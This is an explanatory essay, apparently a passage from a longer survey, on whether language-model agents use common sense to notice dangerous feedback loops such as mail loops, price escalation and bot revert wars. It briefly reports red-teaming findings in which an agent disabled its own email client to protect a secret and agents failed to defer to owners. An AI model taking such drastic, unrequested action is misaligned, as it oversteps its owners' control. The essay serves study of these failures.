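# Common sense in language models and the prediction of dangerous loops between AI agents

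## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a system that learns from large amounts of text how to continue text. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as sending email, running code, buying things and editing files, often over many steps and with little supervision. More and more of the messages that agents receive come from other agents. These exchanges may do damage even when each step is harmless on its own, because every step sets off the next.

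In an invented case, two firms each install an email assistant and instruct it to answer every incoming message promptly and politely. One evening the first assistant confirms a delivery, and the second thanks it. The first replies that it was a pleasure, and the second replies to that. Nothing in either set of instructions will end the exchange, so if each assistant takes a minute to answer, the thread will have grown by 1,440 messages by the next evening.

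A person who opened the thread would need no expertise to end it within seconds. She would know that a machine may be writing the other side, and that a rule to answer every message also applies to replies to her own messages. With that in mind, she would read the whole thread, consider what reply another message would bring, and stop writing. But each assistant handles one new message at a time and follows its instructions correctly. The model inside it could probably have explained mail loops if asked, but it is uncertain whether current models use such knowledge when nobody asks, in settings unlike those in their training.

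*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a similar failure from early 2026. It occurred in a red-teaming study (a test in which people deliberately try to make a system fail) of agents with their own email accounts. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages again and again. The researchers traced this to a missing termination condition, a rule for when a task or exchange is finished. They first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. That fix works for a single agent that keeps rereading its inbox, but it would not stop the two assistants above, because each of their replies arrives unread.

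### Terms

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, memory and instructions that let it act over many steps. A *multi-agent system* is a group of agents that affect one another through messages or a shared environment, such as a market or a code repository. The two email assistants form one, although nobody designed them as a pair. An *interaction loop* is a cycle in which one agent's output changes another's behaviour, which in turn changes the first agent's. Many of these loops are useful, such as a negotiation or an exchange of drafts between an agent that writes code and one that reviews it. A *dangerous loop* causes harm that continues or grows unless something stops it.

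*World knowledge* means general facts that a model can state about how things, people and institutions work. *Common sense* means the ability to apply ordinary world knowledge to a new situation without being prompted to. An exam question about what happens when two auto-responders write to each other measures world knowledge but not common sense, because the question prompts the model to consider the loop. An *unfamiliar setting* is a situation unlike those in a model's training, such as dealing with unknown agents as equals.

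Words like "know" and "notice" describe behaviour here and imply nothing about inner experience. Shapira and colleagues use the same convention when they write that an agent "believed" something.

### How an agent runs

Between turns the model does nothing. A surrounding program runs it, gives it text, and carries out whatever action its output calls for. In OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, that text includes instruction files on every turn, which describe the agent's persona, operating rules, tools and user. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. When a conversation approaches that limit, the framework prompts the agent to save anything important, then compresses the conversation. Saved material goes into a file of lasting notes or a daily log, and the agent can search both later. The agents act through tools,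 which in this study included email, the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line. They could also rewrite their own instruction files.

An incoming message or a timer can activate an agent. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw triggers a "heartbeat", a turn in which the agent goes through a checklist and deals with whatever needs attention. Owners and agents can also schedule jobs for particular times.

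This design makes repetition easy to miss. An agent that wakes to answer the fortieth message in a thread has access to the earlier thirty-nine only if they are still in its context or it looks up a note it wrote about them. A summary such as "exchanged pleasantries with supplier" would be accurate but wouldn't show the repetition. Scheduled wake-ups also keep conversations from ending naturally, because an exchange that has gone quiet can start again at the next heartbeat.

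However, the agents in the study rarely used the clock to schedule work for themselves and mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions. This was true even of one that had been told to act autonomously. The study followed six named agents on two models, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, so it is weak evidence of how often newer agents start tasks without being asked.

### Common sense as a problem in AI

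AI researchers took up common sense soon after the field began. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), which McCarthy and Minsky date to a talk in November 1958, proposed a program called the Advice Taker that people would improve by telling it facts instead of reprogramming it. McCarthy said a program has common sense if it can work out for itself a wide enough range of the direct consequences of what it already knows and what it is told. His worked example was a trip to the airport. The program is told that I am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk around a home and drive around a county. From these premises and some general rules about actions and goals, it was to derive the first step, walking to the car. McCarthy deliberately left out the fact that one can drive from this home to this airport.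 There are n(n−1)/2 facts of that kind for n known places, or 4,950 for a hundred places, and nobody memorizes them all. A program with common sense would have to derive such facts when it needed them.

By the 1980s some programs had impressive expertise in narrow fields, but McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond what their designers had had in mind. In the same year Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down the missing everyday knowledge, largely by hand. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million facts and rules. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls its reception outside Lenat's company lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed, and research moved on to deep learning. Language models then picked up much of the same knowledge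 from text, without anyone entering it fact by fact. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a history of software agents, credits them with some common sense, "albeit imperfectly". Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, were harsher. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. Models have since become much better at questions of this sort, but the error is still instructive because the model had produced the relevant fact and then failed to use it.

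### The frame problem

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel anticipated this difficulty. In the discussion printed with McCarthy's paper, he asked how a machine with countless millions of facts in memory would select the few it should use as premises. McCarthy had partly conceded the point in the paper. He warned that the program should never reason from everything it knows at once, because that would take too long. He wrote that whatever intelligence the program has lies in the procedures that choose the premises, but he only sketched those procedures.

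Philosophers now discuss this as the *frame problem*, the question of how to work out which consequences of an action matter without checking them all. The name comes from a narrower puzzle in logic that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the puzzle with two rules, one stating that painting an object gives it a new colour and the other that moving it gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties then need almost M × N extra rules, or nearly 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Logicians found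 it better to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Getting this to work took years, because in classical logic a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. The encyclopedia describes the technical puzzle as more or less solved.

The wider problem remained unsolved. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how non-magical systems can think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in a given context. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out. It had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon but did not infer that the bomb would come out too. The designers build a second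 robot that deduces the side effects of its plans, and it is still deducing facts about the revolutions of the wagon's wheels when the bomb explodes. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones one by one, when the bomb goes off.

More facts would not have saved any of the three robots. R1 already had the information it needed, and each extra fact would have given the other two more work. Many AI programs avoided that work with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "sleeping dog" policy. They updated whatever an action was meant to change and left everything else as it was. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard would record the cup's new position, but if there was a spoon in the cup, it would fail to record that the spoon had moved too. The email assistants follow much the same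 policy. Each marks a message as answered without recording that its answer has just gone to another machine.

Telling the program to consider only what is relevant doesn't solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. When the robot is making tea, the relevant result of moving the cup is that it can now be filled, but when the robot is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant result is the bare patch of shelf. So the program needs to tell which context it is in, and it can do that only by picking out the relevant features of the situation, which was the original difficulty. Fast search doesn't help either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has thought of combining those words.

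How far the frame problem applies to language models is debatable. The classic arguments were about machines that store knowledge as sentences and draw inferences from them step by step. A language model usually produces something relevant without any visible search, so it resembles Dennett's first robot, R1, more than his second and third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers find the problem in neural networks too. It also notes that people, such as novice chess players, often overlook consequences they had all the information to derive. The sensible standard for an agent is therefore a competent person, who sometimes misses things. The frame problem doesn't prove that models will miss loops, but it does explain why a model's ability to state many facts doesn't settle whether it will. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*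 (2025) turns the problem into a plain-language prompt and gives it to current models. A good answer to such a prompt is useful evidence, but whoever wrote the prompt has already selected some of the relevant facts.

### Four steps of recognition

*Recognition* means realizing, while taking part, that a dangerous loop is under way or about to start. For recognition to end the loop, an agent has to know, notice, anticipate and act.

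*Knowing* here means having the general idea that exchanges can sustain themselves, and that automatic replies to automatic replies are one example. This is ordinary world knowledge, the kind that models learn from text.

To *notice* is to connect that idea with the exchange now in progress. Lenat and Marcus include something like it among the sixteen abilities they say a trustworthy AI needs: a reasoner should sometimes pause partway through a problem, ask how well its current tactic is working, and consider changing it. Dennett mentions an insect that does the opposite, the Sphex wasp, which repeats its routine of checking its burrow "till she drops". To tell the two apart, he suggests asking what the agent would have done if the facts had been different. An assistant that would send the same thank-you to a person, to a machine, and to a machine it has already thanked thirty times hasn't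 noticed anything.

To *anticipate* is to work out what the other agents will do next. Suppose the first assistant notices the loop and writes politely that the two of them should stop. The second assistant has instructions to answer every message, so it replies to agree, which adds two messages to the loop. Only an agent with some model of its counterpart would see that it has to end the loop by not replying, rather than by sending a farewell.

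To *act* is to do something effective, timely and proportionate. This can include not sending a message or handing the matter to a person. Shapira and colleagues judged that their agents carried out subtasks on their own but could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence and they should defer to their owner. That judgement rests on case studies, which the researchers chose to show that failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. An action can also be excessive, as when one of their agents disabled its own email client to protect a secret.

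An agent that fails at any of these four steps lets the loop run until something outside the agent stops it, so fairly good performance at each step can still produce mediocre performance overall. If an agent manages each step nine times in ten, given that it managed the earlier ones, it stops about 66 loops in 100 (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Either agent in a two-agent loop can end it, so if their failures were independent, both would fail to stop only about 12 loops in 100. But two copies of the same model with similar instructions will probably fail on many of the same cases, and the more their failures coincide, the closer that number gets to 34, the number a single agent would miss.

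## How interaction loops form and why they are hard to predict

In the spring of 2011, Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other for $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

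Eisen kept watching the prices and found a daily pattern, which Adweek quotes from his blog. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Multiplying the two multipliers gives the loop's *gain*, the factor by which the price changed in one full turn. Here it was about 1.268, so the price rose by nearly 27 percent a day. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $1 million in 39 days.

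The recorded prices match this pattern. Ten turns at this gain take bordeebook's price from $2,198,177.95 almost exactly to $23,698,655.93, the peak that Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, dates to April 18. Profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23. Bordeebook promptly changed its price to $134.97, again 1.270589 times profnath's, so its rule was still running. On April 23 Anderson saw a price of $237.19. The two multipliers can't produce that figure from $106.23, so one of the sellers had probably changed something by then.

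Each rule made sense to the seller who used it. Druett (2011) reports Eisen's guess that profnath had a copy and wanted to price it slightly below the competition. Bordeebook probably had no copy and would have bought profnath's to fill an order, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit.

Neither rule is dangerous alone. If bordeebook had simply matched profnath's price, the gain would have been 0.9983, and the price would have fallen by half in a little over 400 days. If profnath had charged a fixed price, bordeebook would have stayed 27 percent above it indefinitely. But against profnath's rule, any markup above about 0.17 percent makes the price grow, because 1/0.9983 is about 1.0017. Neither rule had an upper limit or included the price of used copies, which at $35.54 would have shown any human shopper that something was wrong.

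### Gain and delay

The same arithmetic applies to any two agents that each set a quantity in proportion to the other's. If agent A sets x = a·y and agent B sets y = b·x, each round multiplies x by ab, and n rounds multiply it by (ab)ⁿ. This product, ab, is the loop's gain. The quantity grows if the gain is above 1, shrinks if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is 1. In a loop of more agents, the gain is the product of all their multipliers. An agent can't calculate the gain from its own multiplier alone.

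The quantity can also be a number of messages. In the thread between the two polite email assistants, every message brings one reply, so the gain is 1 and the thread continues at a steady pace. If a third assistant joins and all three reply to everyone, every message brings two replies and the gain is 2. The twentieth round would then contain over a million messages.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still be harmful, because it can magnify whatever enters it from outside. If the gain is 0.9 and something adds 1 to the quantity on every turn, the quantity climbs toward 10. In real loops, the gain describes the behavior only until something changes it, such as a budget running out or an owner stepping in.

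A loop's speed matters separately from its gain because it determines how long people have to intervene. Bordeebook and profnath completed one turn a day, which left ten days between Eisen's first sighting and the peak. At one turn a second, the climb from $100 to $1 million would take 39 seconds. In the stock-market crash of May 2010, people had only minutes to react.

Delay can also turn a sensible correction into a problem. Suppose a company is running 90 servers and wants 100. One agent reports the number running every hour, and a second agent then starts or stops as many servers as the difference between 100 and the number in the latest report.

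| Age of the report | Servers running, hour by hour |
|---|---|
| Current | 90, 100, 100, 100 … |
| One hour old | 90, 100, 110, 110, 100, 90, 90, 100 … |
| Two hours old | 90, 100, 110, 120, 120, 110, 90, 70, 60, 70, 100, 140, 170 … |

If the report is current, the second agent starts ten servers and stops. If the report is an hour old, the agent starts ten, then reads a figure from before they started and adds ten more. The number of servers then swings between 90 and 110 for as long as the two agents run. If the report is two hours old, the swings get larger over time. Each correction is right for the figure the agent has, but because that figure is out of date, the corrections cause the swings.

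When a shower's hot water is slow to arrive, people learn to turn the tap a little and wait. Similarly, if the agent corrected only half the difference each hour, the swings would die out even with the two-hour-old report. It could also keep a record of the servers it had already started and allow for them. An agent that wakes on a timer often works from old information, so it needs one of these methods.

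### Four kinds of loop

Loops also differ in what happens on each turn, and therefore in what an agent could detect from inside.

In *repetition*, as in the email thread, each turn is much like the last, and the harm comes from the number of turns. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) includes conversational loops that derail a task among the failures organisations should expect, even when one organisation controls all the agents. No single message in such a loop looks wrong, so an agent has to compare messages to find the fault.

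In *escalation*, each turn is larger or more extreme than the one before, as with the book price. Discussions may escalate too. In standard mathematical models of group opinion, each member moves towards a weighted average of the others' views, so five members who start out thinking an event is 60 to 70 percent likely can never reach 80. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups built on some model families do leave their starting range. The agents may be strengthening one another's views, or the model may have a leaning that didn't show up in the opening statements.

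*Spread by copying* begins when one agent repeats another's error. It becomes a loop when the error gets back to an agent that already held it. Suppose an agent enters a wrong delivery date in a shared file, and a second agent puts that date in a report. The first agent then reads the report and treats it as confirmation. The gain here is the average number of further agents to which each agent passes the error. Reid and colleagues describe two such failures, one in which agents pass on and reinforce unreliable output, and one in which conformity produces a false consensus. They also warn that agents built on similar models tend to have the same weaknesses, which would make it easier for errors to spread between them.

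In *mutual undoing*, each agent reverses what the other has done, so both keep working and nothing changes. The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers run programs called bots to do routine editing. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studied reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. These figures don't mean that bots fight more, because bots make far more edits than people and reverts were a smaller share of their edits. But a dispute between two bots could last for years, typically with a month between reverts, and bots were more likely than people to revert each other in turn. Tsvetkova and colleagues attributed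 this to owners running their bots independently, with no formal way to coordinate them. They thought the conflict had since ended, because most of it involved links between language editions, which Wikipedia moved to a central database in 2013.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) disputed that most of this was conflict. They looked at what the bots were doing in 561,936 reverts between bots, across seven language editions. In one example, human editors changed the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, then changed it back seven months later. Each time, a bot updated a page that redirected readers to the article. The second bot's edit counted as a revert because it returned the page to its state before the first bot's edit, but both bots had done their jobs correctly. Geiger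 and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5 percent of the reverts, and no more than 4 percent, were real conflict. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, which may have inclined them to defend it, but their account is more convincing because they examined the purpose of the edits and published their data.

The real conflicts between bots fit the definition of a dangerous loop well. FrescoBot shortened links that another bot, Mathbot, had written in a needlessly long form, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. This went on unnoticed from April 2010 to October 2012. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete part of the references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, CyberBot II deleted them again, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II labelled its edits as rescued sources, so anyone who relied on the labels would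 have missed the damage.

These results also show how easily an agent could raise a false alarm. Suppose an agent reported a conflict whenever two bots reverted each other's work on the same page more than once, each time within six months. By Geiger and Halfaker's counts, 30,642 reverts would meet this rule, but at most 3,007 of them, about one in ten, may have been conflicts. To tell which reverts were conflicts, an agent would have to know what the other bot was for.

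### Small differences that grow

The book price was easy to predict once Eisen had the two multipliers. Some loops are hard to predict even for someone who knows every rule exactly, because tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives multiplication by a number above 1 as the simplest case of such sensitivity. If two books started a cent apart at around $106, their prices would be more than $2,000 apart when they reached $23 million. That gap is only a hundredth of one percent of the price, so the forecast remains good. Forecasting is much harder when a quantity has to stay within limits, because the differences keep growing while the values rise and fall within the same range. An example is a number x between 0 and 1 that is repeatedly replaced with 4·x·(1 − x). After eight steps, a starting value of 0.300 leads to about 0.45, while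 0.301 leads to about 0.72.

Mathematicians measure this with the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which nearby starting points separate. For a rule that multiplies by c each round, the exponent is the natural logarithm of c, so the book-price loop had an exponent of about 0.24 per round. A common working definition of *chaos* is a positive exponent in a system that stays within limits.

Learning can produce chaos when each player is learning about another learner. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees a lot of rock begins to favour paper, the opponent then moves towards scissors, and the first player has to adapt again. According to *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), Sato and co-workers found that this kind of learning can be chaotic even in simple games. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer tested whether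 such games were exceptions by having two players learn games with many possible moves and random payoffs. Each player kept a score for every move, raised it when the move would have paid well, let old results fade, and favoured the moves with the highest scores. Over a large range of settings, the players never settled on stable strategies, and Galla and Farmer called their behaviour "essentially random" for most purposes. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* extended the work beyond two players and found that complex behaviour was the norm when there were many.

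The weak point of this research is the learning rule it assumes. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even when two players had only two moves each, but it acknowledges that real players may not learn this way and that more sophisticated learners might behave differently. Language-model agents certainly work differently, since during a conversation they respond to changing text instead of updating a table of scores. These results show that agents that adapt to one another can become unpredictable, but researchers have to measure language models directly to find out whether they do.

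Several groups did so in 2026. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds and choose among three options. They first removed all randomness, so that running the same committee twice gave identical transcripts. Then they ran 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or formatting. In nearly all of the 12 scenarios, the committees drifted further apart with each round, and they often ended with different recommendations. When the agents answered once, without discussion, the recommendation often depended less on the wording, so the discussion added to the differences.

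Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always pick its most probable next word. Repeated runs with identical text still differed, and the differences grew. In a health-policy scenario, the distance between runs increased by about 2 percent a round when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. With a mix of models, it increased by about 10 percent a round, enough to double in a little over seven rounds. When each agent saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the differences grew more slowly in all four scenarios tested.

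In a follow-up, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for the point at which two transcripts diverge. They nudged the model's internal state at chosen moments. When the model's two best candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word) were almost tied, the text changed within ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials. When one candidate was well ahead, the text didn't change in any of 2,560 trials. They followed 15 of the changed transcripts to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but only three committees reached a different decision. Because these cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often a changed word leads to a different decision, but they do show that a committee can still reach the same one.

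Interaction can make agents more or less sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The agents had the same persona, written either plainly or more descriptively. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the plain version and 23.0 percent with the descriptive one, a difference of about 75 points. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change made an average difference of only 27 points. Interaction also magnified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly weakened it for DeepSeek V3.2. The descriptive persona may carry hints that the plain one lacks, so this test is less clean than one that changes only the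 formatting.

This evidence supports the conclusion that small differences in wording can change what a group of models decides, and that discussion often makes this worse. It doesn't establish chaos in the mathematical sense. Shimao and colleagues say they haven't proved it, and their fully repeatable experiments used a small model, with 7 billion parameters, that is far less capable than the strongest current ones. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a review, lists the Lyapunov exponent of text generation among the things nobody has yet measured.

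Better world knowledge would do little about this. The same review points out that weather forecasts have a limited range however accurate the initial measurements are. Similarly, a committee member with excellent general knowledge still couldn't tell which near-tie would change the vote, but it could recognise that the decision might depend on the wording and suggest repeating the discussion with the question rephrased. Recognising a loop is easier than forecasting its result. An agent can see that prices are influencing each other without knowing what the next price will be.

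### Unknown rules and too many combinations

Loops are also hard to predict because agents usually don't know one another's rules. Bordeebook's owner could not look up profnath's multiplier. Wikipedia requires bot owners to describe each task publicly and get it approved, but two bots could still end up with conflicting instructions. In August 2009, editors decided to rename a category of Nintendo games. An administrator gave the new name to Cydebot but forgot to change the page that RussBot relied on, so RussBot moved every article back and Cydebot moved them all again. RussBot's developer was watching closely and soon fixed the problem.

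An agent can learn a good deal about a loop without knowing anything about the other agent. Profnath's program could have found the gain by dividing each day's price by the previous day's. After a few days of getting 1.268, it would have had good evidence that the price was growing at a constant rate. That calculation wouldn't have explained the growth or shown how to stop it. Eisen could explain it because he knew that a seller may advertise goods it doesn't have, and must then charge more than its supplier.

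Better world knowledge could help most in predicting the behaviour of an unfamiliar agent. With knowledge of how resellers, auto-responders and purchasing departments usually behave, a model can make a reasonable prediction and then check it against what the agent does. The prediction will be less reliable when the other agent is also a language model. That agent's behaviour can't be described by a single multiplier because it depends on private instructions, stored notes and the wording of the latest message, and its owner can change any of these overnight.

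The third reason is the number of possible combinations. Three agents that can all message one another can form five different loops: three between pairs, and one around all three in each direction. Five agents can form 84, and ten can form more than 1.1 million. Each agent may also follow many different rules, and the order of events matters. Galla and Farmer mention that the board game go, which has two players and simple rules, allows about 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves. Nobody can check more than a tiny share of these possibilities in advance.

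World knowledge can make that number less important, though it doesn't reduce it. Someone who understands the book-price case will see the same danger when two programs set prices for hotel rooms or advertising space based on each other's prices, even if they have never seen those programs before. People deal with most new situations this way, by treating them as examples of something familiar.

The method fails when a combination behaves differently from its parts. In the health-policy scenario that Shimao and colleagues ran on commercial models, giving the agents roles more than doubled the rate at which runs drifted apart, from 0.022 to 0.054 on their logarithmic scale. Mixing different models without roles raised it to 0.095. A mixed committee with roles had a rate of 0.052, slightly lower than with roles alone, though anyone who knew the first two results would probably have expected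 it to be the least stable.

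## What models know about loops when asked

The easiest way to find out whether a model understands loops is to ask it about one or show it a record of one. Its answer is evidence of what it knows, but not that it would notice the same loop while taking part in it. Few tests cover loops between agents directly, so most of the evidence comes from tests of everyday reasoning and of reasoning about feedback.

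### Everyday questions

Researchers use *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare models. One of the earliest for common sense was the Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque and colleagues described in 2012. In each schema, the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The parcel didn't fit through the letterbox because it was too wide", "it" means the parcel, but if the last word changes to "narrow", "it" means the letterbox. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so the reader has to know how parcels and letterboxes work.

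Later benchmarks are much larger. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists 44,000 pronoun questions in WinoGrande and about 12,000 questions in CommonsenseQA, which covers knowledge that is obvious to people. A CommonsenseQA-style question might ask where someone would leave a wet umbrella and offer a hall stand, a bookshelf and a bed. HellaSwag gives the start of an everyday scene and asks for the most plausible continuation. For example, a woman who fills a kettle and switches it on is more likely to wait for it to boil than to put it in the washing machine.

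The best models now score close to people on most common-sense tests, according to *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026). Some of that success may come from clues in the answer options. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an audit of HellaSwag that found ungrammatical options. The audit also found that models often picked the same ending when the text before it was irrelevant.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether common-sense benchmark scores help predict how well models do on other tasks. They gave 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) four common-sense benchmarks, a revised version of each, and eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as understanding an indirect request. They then tried to predict how each family of models would do on those eight tasks from the results of the other families.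 They checked whether adding common-sense scores improved predictions that already used each model's size and its scores on general tests.

The improvement was clearest for two of the eight tasks, one about characters' mistaken beliefs and the other about whether a series of physical events makes sense. Common-sense scores did little to predict which models would detect sarcasm or judge a speaker's emotions. The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals, although one of them, a cleaned-up HellaSwag, had dropped about 85 percent of the questions. The two tasks with a clear link matter for loops because an agent in a loop has to track what its counterpart believes and what its own actions have changed. But the largest model had 72 billion parameters and some tasks had only a few dozen items, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest current models.

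Tang's own benchmark has 100 questions that are meant to be trivial for people and hard for models. In one, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the model has to choose between walking there and sailing. The right answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock to be repaired, but the short distance makes walking seem sensible. The best of the eight models Tang tested, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra reasoning time, got 80.3 percent of the answers right, and GPT-4o got 39.7 percent. Questions like the one about the boat were among the hardest, with an average score of 40 percent.

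Models did best on questions about growth, averaging 95 percent. Tang suggests that they have seen many classic puzzles of this type, such as the one about lily pads that double in number every day. This is encouraging for loops that escalate, because a model that can solve the lily-pad puzzle could probably also explain, if asked, why a book price that rises 27 percent a day will soon be absurdly high.

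Tang argues that the models knew about boats and repairs but failed to use that knowledge when the wording suggested a different answer. If so, they had world knowledge but not enough common sense. The 80 percent figure doesn't measure a model's common sense in general, because Tang built the questions around mistakes that models were already known to make. Tang also didn't formally test people. The paper reports ten runs of each question but only 300 responses per model, which would be three runs. Newer models have since replaced most of those it covers.

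*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length were almost perfect where everyday reasoning agrees with textbook logic, but matched everyday reasoning much less well where the two differ. Such differences are common in conversation. If someone says "I'll call if I'm late", people assume that she won't call if she is on time, although her words don't strictly imply it. Instructions to agents depend on the same kind of understanding. For example, "Answer every message" has unwritten exceptions, such as a thank-you from an auto-responder.

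Even a perfect score on these tests would be weak evidence that a model can recognise loops. A test question is usually a few lines long and contains everything that matters, whereas a mail loop can run over dozens of messages, most of which may no longer be in the agent's context. The test question also has one right answer, but in practice a fifth exchange of drafts between two agents could be useful or wasteful, depending on what the drafts are for. The biggest difference is that a test question prompts the model to look for a problem, while an email assistant in a loop just receives another polite message.

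### Questions about feedback

System dynamics, the study of how feedback and delay affect behaviour over time, offers tests that are closer to the subject. Its basic terms are *stock*, a quantity that accumulates, and *flow*, the rate at which something enters or leaves the stock. The water in a bath is a stock, and the tap and the drain control its flows. A typical task is to graph the stock, given how the flows change over time. People often assume that the water level falls as soon as the tap starts to close, but it keeps rising as long as more water comes in than goes out. A backlog of messages can likewise keep growing after the rate of new messages has started to drop.

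In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams*, Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three models the midterm and final exams from a graduate course that 28 students had taken. The models got the exam papers and a one-line instruction to answer the questions.

| Average mark out of 100 | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm exam | 78 | 76 | 60 | 67 |
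| Final exam | 72 | 76 | 67 | 59 |
| Graphs of stocks and flows (midterm) | 80 | 60 | 13 | 91 |
| Growth of a forest (midterm) | 76 | 76 | 64 | 58 |
| Finding faults in equations (final) | 87 | 93 | 87 | 34 |

The forest question describes a loop in which three quarters of the mature trees produce 800 seeds each per year, and one seed in 10,000 grows. A mature tree lives another 20 years on average, so it produces 0.75 × 800 × 20 / 10,000 = 1.2 new trees. Because this gain is above 1, the forest keeps growing. All three models scored above the class average on this question, which also required a diagram of the loop.

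The models did worst on the graphs, mainly because they described the curves in words when the exam asked for a drawing. Çetiner and colleagues judged most of these descriptions reasonable, so the low marks probably understate what the models knew. The test was small, with one midterm and one final, and one of the authors marked it. The students were a strong comparison group because they had just studied the subject. In several earlier studies of university students, fewer than half solved stock-and-flow problems correctly.

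Another common exercise is to turn a written description into a *causal loop diagram*. Arrows connect the quantities, and each arrow has a plus sign if the quantities it connects move in the same direction or a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces any change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it. The book-price loop has two plus signs, because a higher price from either seller raised the other's. If a model gave one of those arrows a minus sign, its diagram would show a loop that counteracts changes, and the model would wrongly predict that the price will settle down.

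GPT-4o made errors of this kind in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025), whose log of failed tests includes cases where it gave a link the wrong sign in a single reinforcing loop of three, five or six variables. Çetiner and colleagues cite a 2024 tool that found about 60 percent of the causal links and feedback loops in a text, and later work in which accuracy fell as the systems became more complex. These results are for older models, and the exam marks suggest newer ones are better. The effect of complexity may matter more, because even a small group of agents can form many loops.

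### Judging a record of what an agent did

In some tests, a model reads a record of an agent's behaviour and judges whether it was safe. Each record in *R-Judge* (2024) covers several turns in which an agent reasons, acts and receives results while carrying out a user's instruction. Trained annotators labelled every record safe or unsafe and described the risk. In TS-Bench, a successor from 2026, the model must judge whether an action would create a risk before the agent takes it. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the model is given the tools the agent can use, the history so far and the action the agent is about to take.

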